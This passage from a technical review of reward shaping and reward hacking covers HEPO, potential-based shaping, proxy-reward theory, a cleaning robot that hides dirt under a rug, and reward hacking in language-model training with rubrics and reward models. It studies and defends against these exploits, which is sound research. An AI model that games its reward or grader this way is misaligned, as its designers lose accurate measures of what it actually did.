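EIPO and HEPO compare π with different policies, which can change the outcome in the corridor. With the plain bonus of 0.5 for each step right, π_H, the policy trained on the bonus alone, loops forever and has a task return of 0. The policy that maximises the sum of the two rewards does the same, so it is no worse than π_H and satisfies HEPO's constraint. As a result, α stays at zero and the agent never reaches the goal. EIPO compares π with a policy trained on the task reward alone, which has a task return of 0.81 if it has learned the route. The multiplier then rises until it passes 0.87, where the direct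 route becomes better than the loop. If the task-only policy has never found the goal, its task return is 0 and EIPO's constraint doesn't help either.

The corridor example generalizes. Suppose training were perfect, so that π had the highest possible sum of task and designed return, and π_H the highest possible designed return. Then π couldn't do worse than π_H on the task, because π_H's designed return is at least as high and its sum would be higher. HEPO's constraint would therefore always hold, and HEPO would learn the same policy as adding the two rewards. The constraint can only correct imperfect training, so it doesn't remove a loop that is the best policy for the sum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that HEPO converges to the best policy for the task.

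### Twenty-nine robot tasks and twelve students

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, including walking, flying and manipulating objects with two hands. Experts had already put a lot of work into the designed rewards. In some tasks, the task reward measured progress or tracking accuracy, and in the rest it was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The team ran each method five times and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and a policy trained on the designed reward alone got 1.

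Agents trained only on the task reward generally did worse than agents that had an expert-designed reward, and the potential-based version did no better than the task reward alone. HuRL and EIPO beat the task reward alone but not the designed reward alone. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight scored slightly below the designed reward alone. HEPO had the highest typical score and reliably improved on the designed reward, but not in every run. In a random pair of runs on the same task, one with HEPO and one with only the designed reward, HEPO has a 62% chance of scoring higher, where 50% would mean no difference.

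On three of the tasks, the researchers replaced π_H in HEPO's constraint with a policy trained only on the task reward, as in EIPO. Performance dropped, sometimes below that of the designed reward alone. The comparison policy in HEPO also collects half of the data, so part of the drop may come from poorer data rather than from the changed constraint. Results also got worse when the two policies took turns collecting data.

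The second test used less polished rewards. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each wrote a reward for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. They trained an agent, watched videos of it, revised the reward and tried again. Half of them used HEPO and half used PPO, a standard training algorithm, so that the rewards would not all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then trained new agents on all twelve final rewards. In the table, a score of 1 means an agent performed as well as one trained on the experts' reward, and each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

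| Method | Score | Chance of beating the designed reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Designed reward alone | 0.44 | 50% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based version | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did clearly better than training on the designed reward alone for 9 of the 12 rewards. In three cases, the student used much the same terms as the experts but weighted them differently. For example, one student gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1, where the experts used 7.5. PPO did worse with these three rewards than with the experts' version, while HEPO came close to the experts' level or exceeded it.

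In two other rewards, the distance term had the wrong sign, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO's constraint helps little here, because a policy that moves away from the cabinet sets a very low standard. The task reward, which HEPO includes in the sum, can still help. Across the twelve rewards, HEPO's score correlated at 0.9 with the score of the designed reward alone, so HEPO makes better use of a design but still depends on its quality.

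The gap between 0.94 and 0.44 probably overstates the effect of the constraint, because HEPO receives the task reward and the policy trained on the designed reward alone does not. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the sum of the two rewards without the constraint, so it can't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of adding the task reward. The 29-task benchmark does include that baseline, so it is better evidence for the constraint, though the gain there is smaller.

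### What the potential-based version tested

The potential-based agents scored poorly on the benchmark, but the theorem allows this, so the results don't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the invariance guarantee "rarely holds in practice". A counterexample would be a task in which correct shaping changes which policy has the highest return.

The potential-based version also had a poor potential. A potential should estimate how much return is still to come, but Lee and colleagues used the designed reward for a single step:

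shaping reward = γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ.

For the four-legged "Ant" robot, the designed reward already includes the progress made during the step. Taking the difference again rewards the robot for speeding up rather than for moving. At γ = 0.99, a robot that gains a steady 0.1 per step gets 0.099 − 0.1 = −0.001, a small penalty for running well at a constant speed.

Many of these rewards also depend on the action, for example through a penalty for effort. The formula leaves out the correction that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced for action-dependent potentials, so wasteful movements look better than they are, and the original theorem doesn't cover this version.

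HuRL had a similar handicap, because it also needs an estimate of long-term value but received the designed reward for a single step. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues ran HuRL's own code on a task in which an arm reaches for a target, using an estimate based on the distance to the target, and HuRL and HEPO did equally well. HuRL's score of 0.00 in the students' task therefore reflects the input more than the method itself.

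A better potential wouldn't necessarily have improved the result. Cheng and colleagues used estimates that depend only on the state, some based on distance and some learned from earlier runs, and potential-based shaping still did worse than no shaping on their simulated robots. They say this happened because the agent kept planning over the full horizon when it could have used a shorter one, and because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which their training algorithm is very sensitive. They tuned that algorithm's learning rates and discount factor on the original reward, then tuned HuRL's own settings. Retuning for the potential-based reward might have narrowed the gap.

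Methods that preserve the best policy did well in other experiments. Potentials learned from a vision-language model sped up training on five robot tasks, and ADOPS beat the plain exploration bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The evidence therefore doesn't show that these methods generally perform poorly.

A more careful version of Lee and colleagues' claim could be true. Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantee holds in modern systems only under certain conditions, and names stored experience, learned value estimates and reward rescaling as parts that need checking. A program that breaks one of those conditions may lose policy invariance even though the formula for the shaping reward is correct. To show that this happens, researchers would have to examine the program, not just compare scores.

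### A constant that should make no difference

Adding a constant to every potential except those of the end states doesn't change the best policy, as in the lava-pit example. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis of tasks that never end, adding a constant to h changes neither the regret nor the bias of any given policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to the potentials can determine whether an agent learns the task at all.

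Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end state raises the reward by b for each step that doesn't end the episode. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, those potentials fall by 100 and each of those steps earns 1 more. The step that ends the episode earns 100 more, because the end state's potential stays at zero.

The constant matters because of how Q-learning starts. Suppose every action begins with the same value, Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate rises only if the total reward, including shaping, is above (1 − γ)Q₀. If nearly every action passes this test, the agent keeps repeating whatever it happened to try first. If nearly every action fails, it has to work through all the alternatives before it can benefit from the hint. Müller and Kudenko therefore choose

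b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − (the usual task reward for a step),

so that steps towards a higher potential tend to pass and other steps tend to fail.

The first test used a grid where the potential was a perfect guide to the goal. With γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, the right value of b was −0.05, 0 or 0.05, depending on whether the starting values were −1, 0 or 1. The agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched, and an error of 0.05 per step was enough to prevent this. Even using the optimal values as the potential failed when all starting values were 1 or −1 and training lasted 100,000 steps.

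The effect also appeared with DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. Over ten runs for each value, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable success, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In cart-pole, where every step gives a reward of +1, agents with b at or below zero learned faster than agents without shaping, while agents with b above zero scored close to zero. This is probably because a positive b immediately rewards the agent for ending the episode, which in cart-pole means dropping the pole.

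The same reward is a weakness of the method. When each step on the grid gave a reward of -1, the right constant created a large reward for ending an episode, even if the episode ended only because time ran out. Some agents learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had stopped.

Discounting causes a related problem for robots that move a little at each step. At γ = 0.99, an agent at a potential of 1 gets a negative shaping reward for any increase in potential smaller than about 0.01, so such a robot could be penalized for most of its progress. Müller and Kudenko replace the potential with 32 raised to the power of the potential. Any increase in the original potential above about 0.003 then earns a positive shaping reward, whatever its current value.

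The size of the potential matters as well. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues note in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that finding the right scale takes tuning, which uses up some of the experience that shaping was meant to save. A single untuned potential is therefore a weak test of potential-based shaping, though it fairly represents what a designer gets without tuning, which is part of Lee and colleagues' complaint. Müller and Kudenko didn't test PPO, the algorithm in most of the HEPO experiments, so the constant may matter less in those experiments.

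### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A fair test would give every method the same human knowledge in a form it can use. Researchers could start with the students' twelve rewards and the 29 benchmark tasks, train a policy on each designed reward, and estimate that policy's task return from each state. This estimate would serve as h in HuRL and as the potential in potential-based shaping, where it would be set to zero at end states. HEPO and the plain sum would use the original designed reward. Each method would get the same number of runs to tune its settings, including the constant and scale of the potential and the weight in the sum. The researchers would also have to handle time limits correctly, because Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that cutting episodes short introduces a bias under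 potential-based shaping.

They would then record the task return at many points during training and continue well beyond the usual stopping point. Some tasks should be small enough for a program to calculate the best policy exactly, so that they can tell whether an agent that stops improving has found that policy or is stuck. Some of the designed rewards should let an agent collect reward repeatedly by going in a loop, like the bonus in the corridor.

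The two views predict different results. If Lee and colleagues are right about what designers need, HEPO should lead at every practical amount of training, and the potential-based agents should catch up only beyond that. If invariance has practical value, HEPO should lead early on the tasks with a loop, then level off or get worse as it learns to exploit the bonus, while the potential-based agents keep improving and overtake it. Designers could use that crossover point to judge how much training is needed before the guarantee is useful.

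## Can a combined reward be proof against reward hacking?

Policy invariance protects a correct task reward from a bad hint. But in many of the methods described so far, part of the reward is a proxy, such as a reward model or a correction fitted to people's judgements. Researchers disagree about how well a learned or unbiased component can protect an agent trained on such a mixture. In theory, protection against all possible hacks is impossible, but some protection is possible relative to a policy that people already know.

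### Rewards that never disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the first reward but strictly lower on the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that raises its proxy reward can never lower its true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true reward of 1. The table gives the scores of three policies under the true reward, two proxies that leave out rooms, and the true reward with potential-based shaping, where the starting state has a potential of 0.5.

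| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom | True reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The attic-and-bedroom proxy ranks those two policies equally, but it never reverses the true order of any two sets of rooms.

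That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin each morning and cleans the whole house with probability 7/12 and nothing otherwise. On average it earns 1.75 in true reward and 1.17 on the proxy. Always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 2 in true reward and 1 on the proxy. The robot therefore scores higher on the proxy by tossing the coin, even though it earns less true reward.

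The coin matches the fixed policy's true reward at a probability of 2/3 and its proxy reward at a probability of 1/2. At any probability between the two, the true and proxy rewards rank the coin and the fixed policy in opposite orders. The same method works in general unless the two probabilities are equal for every policy, in which case the two rewards rank all policies alike.

This argument works only if the robot remembers the toss all day. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that make a fresh random choice in each state. Two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all such policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. The agent can still vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction, so for any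 other pair of rewards, some small change will raise one score and lower the other.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives this result from a broader theorem that also covers simulator errors. Even with a perfect reward, an agent trained in a slightly inaccurate simulator can prefer the worse of two policies.

For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists, even one that ranks the policies slightly differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies for states and actions must not all lie on a single line. A designer who picks from five finished policies is therefore better off than a training algorithm that can adjust probabilities continuously, but still has to find the right proxy.

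### Why potentials escape the theorem

Potential-based shaping lowers every score in the last column of the table by 0.5, so the ranking stays the same. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify all the changes to a reward that preserve the ranking in a given environment. A designer can add potential-based shaping, multiply the reward by a positive number, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. Together, the two results imply that every useful proxy that is unhackable over all policies is the true reward, altered only in these ways.

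Jenner and colleagues prove that if an added term leaves the best policies unchanged for every possible task reward, the term on its own must give all policies the same score. A potential-based term therefore doesn't favor any policy over another, so it can't introduce a hack, but it also can't remove one, as in the corridor with broken glass.

A correction fitted to human judgements, by contrast, has to change how the reward ranks policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that only potential-based changes shift the return of every path from a given state by the same amount. Such a shift leaves the ranking unchanged, so a useful correction can't be potential-based. Unless the corrected reward ranks all policies correctly, it still puts some pair in the wrong order. The guarantee that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for their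 repaired reward covers only two policies, the trained one and the reference policy.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It takes into account policies that training would almost never find, and it treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one. It also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective, although an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to learn one. A reward that is hackable by this definition may therefore cause no trouble in practice, and only experiments can show how often such rewards do cause trouble.

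### What more capable agents did with wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic rules, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some rewards gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. The researchers then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

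Training with five of the nine rewards led to low true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew. In the motorway task, the proxy rewards average speed, but the real aim is short journeys. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones blocked the slip road so that the cars already on the motorway, which were more numerous, kept moving fast. Longer training, finer control and better information also lowered the true reward in some tests.

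The other four rewards did not cause this harm. In *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive without shooting. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their real game score.

Even when hacking had occurred, the proxy and true rewards usually remained positively correlated in the trained agents, though less strongly than early in training. A designer who checks only for a positive correlation could therefore miss the hacking.

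Pan and colleagues also tried to detect reward hacking automatically by comparing a policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. They tested three detectors on five sets of policies. The detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 45% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one set.

### A guarantee relative to a known policy

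*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that better fits how designers work. A designer chooses average speed as a proxy because faster traffic means shorter journeys in ordinary driving. The definition therefore requires a proxy to have a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

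Their guarantee depends on how far the new policy's visits differ from those of the reference policy. They measure this with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum of (new share of visits − old share)²/old share,

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and later visits count for less because of discounting. If each reward is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, then

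gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

This holds because the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. A change in visits can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so any further gain on the proxy must come from the true reward.

Suppose the reference policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four situations, and the correlation is 0.8.

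| | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy | Cautious policy | Extreme policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 1 | −0.05 | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Situation B | 1 | 1.65 | 25% | 30% | 0% |
| Situation C | −1 | −0.8 | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Situation D | −1 | −0.8 | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average true reward | | | 0 | 0.16 | −0.05 |

For the cautious policy, χ² is 0.04, so the remainder explains at most 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12 of the proxy gain of 0.2. The formula therefore guarantees a true gain of at least (0.2 − 0.12)/0.8 = 0.1, and the actual gain is 0.16. For the extreme policy, χ² is 3, so the remainder could explain 0.6 × √3 = 1.04, which is more than the whole proxy gain of 1. The formula then guarantees no true gain, and the policy does slightly worse than the reference policy.

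Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does anything the reference policy never does. They also prove that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are tasks where a policy could improve on both rewards but the formula never guarantees a gain. In these tasks, the reference policy scores best after the penalty is subtracted, so the agent misses the improvement.

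Potential-based shaping can distort the correlation, which compares rewards step by step, because shaping changes when rewards arrive. On the direct route through the four-cell corridor, the task reward over the three steps is 0, 0 and 1, and the shaped reward is 0.45, 0.4 and 0. Their correlation is about −0.99, although both rewards rank all policies the same way. A designer who combines shaping with the correlation-based penalty should calculate the correlation and the penalty from the unshaped proxy, then add the shaping.

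### Visited states and action probabilities

A common alternative is to limit how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the reference policy. This is much easier to calculate, but small differences can build up over many steps. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge for 500 steps. If it has a 0.1% chance of stepping off at each step, it has a 61% chance of staying on to the end. Raising the chance of stepping off by 0.9 percentage points, to 1%, lowers its chance of staying on to 0.7%. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

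Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects almost any penalty on action probabilities. No matter how the designer scales the penalty, some task has a policy that beats the reference policy on the penalised proxy but does worse on the true reward. The exception is a task with a single decision, such as a language model writing one complete answer to a prompt, where the two kinds of limit are equivalent.

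They also prefer χ² to the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the change in visits. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often as the reference policy, the logarithm is about 4.6, while the corresponding χ² term is about 100.

They tested both kinds of limit on the tomato grid and on versions of three tasks from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher scores are better, and traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

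| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Limit on action probabilities (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Limit on visited states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Limiting visits beat limiting action probabilities in all four tasks, by a large margin in the insulin and tomato tasks. In the pandemic task, limiting visits achieved only a small part of what training on the true reward did.

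The insulin task also shows that what counts as reward hacking depends on which objective is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, so an agent that protected the patient with expensive amounts of insulin counted as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues instead treated health risk as the true objective and cost as the proxy.

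These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The method estimates how far the visits differ by training a second neural network to tell the two policies' experience apart. That network had too little training, so the agent still entered states the reference policy never visited. Training it more thoroughly made this happen less often.

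The same paper proposes training the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. On the rescaled rewards, this gives a different guarantee:

gain in true reward ≥ ρ × (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²).

For the cautious policy, the second term is zero and the guaranteed gain is 0.16, which equals the gain in the table. The earlier formula guaranteed only 0.1. In five test environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case scores than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. But the designer still has to guess the correlation. The researchers trained policies at several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. In states the reference policy never visits, the worst case has no limit,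 and the researchers excluded attempts that reached such states from the scores.

### When an accurate reward model gives a bad policy

A reward model is the same kind of proxy. If it predicts well on new data from the policy that produced its training data, it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it may still be wrong about behaviour that is rare or absent in the data.

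Suppose a reward model should give a robot 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for failing. It scores 999 of 1,000 recorded attempts correctly, but gives 2 instead of 0 to an attempt in which the robot dropped the parcel into a recycling bin beside the door. Its average error on the recordings is 0.002. An agent that maximises this model's reward puts every parcel in the bin, so the average error on its attempts is 2. The model would still be 99.9% accurate on more recordings from the same source. A learned correction to a designer's reward has the same weakness, so it can fix the designer's mistake and add a new one in situations that are rare in the data.

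Accuracy also treats all errors alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which ones matter when a language model learns by policy gradient, the usual method of raising the probability of well-rewarded answers. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has a score that determines its probability, and training changes the score at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

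Suppose a model can give three answers, and a faulty proxy gives the mediocre one no reward.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rate of change | Faulty proxy | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 69% | 0 | −0.131 | 0 | −0.007 |
| Mediocre | 30% | 0.6 | 0.123 | 0 | −0.003 |
| Best | 1% | 1 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.010 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's score rises 15 times as fast as the best answer's, because the model already gives the mediocre answer far more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay training this way for an arbitrarily long time. The faulty proxy raises only the best answer's score, so its error helps. The reverse error, giving a bad answer a middling reward, can do harm even without causing reward hacking, because the policy can get stuck on that answer on the way to better ones.

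Other errors make little difference. A wrong reward usually doesn't attract the policy if it is still below the current average, or if it is for an answer that the policy almost never gives. The second case seems to contradict the recycling-bin example, but the amount of training differs, and a rare error that is harmless in a short run can ruin a long one. Their theorem guarantees that such an error stays harmless only if the answer's probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. In a simple case, each extra unit of time divides the threshold by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

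The theorems assume a single question, a simple type of policy and exact gradients, so they don't establish how long a real system can safely be trained. They do explain why a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the policy it produces, because the result also depends on the starting policy and the training algorithm.

### Penalising known exploits

A designer who knows how an agent will cheat can penalise that behaviour directly. Osei (2026) combines such a penalty with potential-based shaping in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot has 40 steps to clear four patches of dirt from a five-by-five grid. It can carry dirt to a bin, one patch at a time, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, so it can't distinguish hidden dirt from removed dirt. The potential is the negative of the robot's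 distance to its next target, either dirt or the bin.

Shaping helps the robot find dirt, but it can't make delivering the dirt better than covering it. An agent trained on the sensor reading and shaping alone covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. An agent trained with these penalties covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

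The penalty events account exactly for the difference between the sensor's reading and real cleaning. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so

patches the sensor counts as gone = patches delivered + penalty events.

If a program stopped the robot after K penalty events, the sensor's count could exceed the number of patches actually cleaned by at most K. Osei didn't test such a hard limit.

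The experiment is weaker evidence than the equation. It used one layout, and the penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. Half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of real cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's real cleaning fell back towards the unpenalised agent's level, so the penalty alone may not be enough. Osei reports that the final agent never abandoned dirt, but lists one penalty event for it. The agent covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode still carrying a patch.

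The equation works because the designer built the task and knew every way to fool the sensor. In a larger task, an agent can find an exploit that nobody has listed, and the penalty doesn't apply to it.

### Choosing a protection

No combined reward is proof against hacking in general, so the choice of protection depends on what the designer can trust. If the task reward is sound, potential-based shaping adds no new way to hack it, and methods such as HEPO can use it to check a designed reward. Without a sound task reward, the designer can rely on an acceptable reference policy instead. Limiting how far the states the agent visits differ from that policy's keeps the agent from doing worse than the policy, provided that the estimate of the correlation is right and the agent stays where the reference policy has been. However, the agent then can't discover anything the reference policy never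 does. A designer with neither a sound task reward nor an acceptable reference policy can only penalise known exploits and keep checking the agent for others.

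## Do the findings carry over to language models?

In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is a piece of text, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). In the standard description that Yang and colleagues give, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so the only randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. The discount factor is usually 1 because every answer is finite. Tool calls, such as running a program or opening a file, make this more complicated because the tool's reply becomes part of the state and an episode can include many calls before any reward arrives.

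For language models, people can also write rules for good answers, rubrics (lists of criteria for a grader to mark), length penalties, and checks that compare a final answer with a known one, but few could write a potential for a half-finished essay. An answer check serves as the task reward. Where no check exists, developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and train the language model on the reward model's scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

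With these changes, potential-based shaping has no effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the most common training methods and the one behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each answer's total reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the shaping rewards for any answer add up to −Φ(prompt). Every total in the group therefore shifts by the same amount, and the training signal does not change. A bonus can affect the signal only if it adds different totals to different answers in the group, and it can then change which answer is best.

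### Rules added to a reward model

OpenAI researchers tried an early combination of rules and a reward model. As Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain, human comparisons of answers to unsafe requests are expensive, go out of date when the policy changes, and reflect the annotators' own habits. Some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm preferred those with a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The researchers therefore kept a reward model that measured only helpfulness, and added written rules to it:

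total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the features φ are probabilities that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user". A language model acting as a grader estimates these probabilities. To fit the weights w, the researchers generated artificial answers of known quality, from ideal to unacceptable, and looked for weights that made the total reward rank them correctly.

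Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to a detailed answer to a dangerous request and −1 to a polite refusal. If the rules subtract 4 for complying and add 1 for refusing politely, the totals are −2 and 0, so the refusal scores higher. With a penalty of 2, the two would tie, so designers have to choose the weights with the reward model's scores in mind.

Mu and colleagues scored the trained models on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, which falls if either is low. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety comparisons and 95.8 for one trained only for helpfulness. It was about as safe as the model trained on human comparisons but refused far fewer harmless requests. The researchers used only 518 human-labelled answers to tune the grader's instructions. The grader has to be capable, though, as the largest one judged 93.6%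 of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%.

Here the written rules correct a learned reward, which is the reverse of the robot experiments of Cao and colleagues, where a learned correction was applied to a reward that people had written. The rules are plain bonuses and penalties meant to change which answer is best, so policy invariance would defeat their purpose.

Rubrics extend the idea from safety to the general quality of an answer, but they have the same weakness because a model can learn to satisfy the grader without writing a better answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), *Eat Your Precision* (2026) and *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) propose ways to reduce this reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) addresses the same problem in reward models fitted to preferences.

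### Confining a reward model within an answer check

Answer checks make mistakes too, mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. The best rule-based check accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and no wrong ones, while the strictest accepted only 10.1% of the correct ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

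Their method, HERO, uses the check to sort the answers into two groups and the reward model to rank the answers within each group:

- an answer that fails the check gets −α + 2αp
- an answer that passes gets 1 − β + 2βp

Here p is the answer's position within its group, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score to 1 for the highest. Suppose α and β are both 0.1, two wrong answers have reward-model scores of 6 and 2, and two correct ones have 5 and 1. The reward model alone would rank a wrong answer highest, but HERO gives the wrong answers 0.1 and −0.1 and the correct ones 1.1 and 0.9. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, every answer that passes the check scores higher than every answer that fails it.

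Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell of the table gives the average score on tests with easily checked answers, then the average on tests that need a language model as judge. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Answer check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
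| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average every time. Training on hard-to-check problems with the check alone made the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests. HERO also had the highest averages with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, although it scored below both other methods on one test after training on easily checked problems. Simply blending the two signals made training unstable, much as plain bonuses did in the robot and grid tasks. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference.

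Most of the benefit came from ranking the wrong answers. Giving every correct answer the same reward and grading only the wrong ones raised the score from 59.4 to 61.4 on easily checked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard-to-check ones. This makes sense for GRPO, which learns nothing from a question when every answer gets the same reward.

It also exposes a risk. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers all fail and HERO gives them −0.05, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.05, the resulting signals are about −1.3, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.3, which are as large as those in a group with two correct and two wrong answers. The narrow range therefore limits the reward model's influence only when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. On questions the language model always gets wrong, the reward model alone determines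 the signals, so any fault in it can affect what the language model learns.

HERO also gives more weight, up to a factor of 2, to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. This raised the score on one hard-to-check test from 69.4 to 73.2. The same division would cancel any factor that multiplies all the rewards for a question, so the weight only has an effect if it is applied after the division.

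### Paying a bonus only for correct answers

A language model rewarded only for correct answers tends to settle on one way of solving problems. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, which adds an exploration bonus for answers that differ from the model's other answers to the same question. One version of the bonus measures how little an answer's wording overlaps with the others, and another measures the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer.

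The researchers present the bonus as potential-based, with an answer's diversity as the potential, and state a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But they don't set the potential to zero at the end of the answer. They calculate that the shaping rewards add up to γᵀd, where T is the answer's length in tokens and d is the diversity of the finished answer. That total depends on what the model writes, which is the error Grześ identified in episodes that end. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but the bonus would then vanish from the total and GRPO would ignore it.

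What protects DIVER in practice is a set of simple restrictions:

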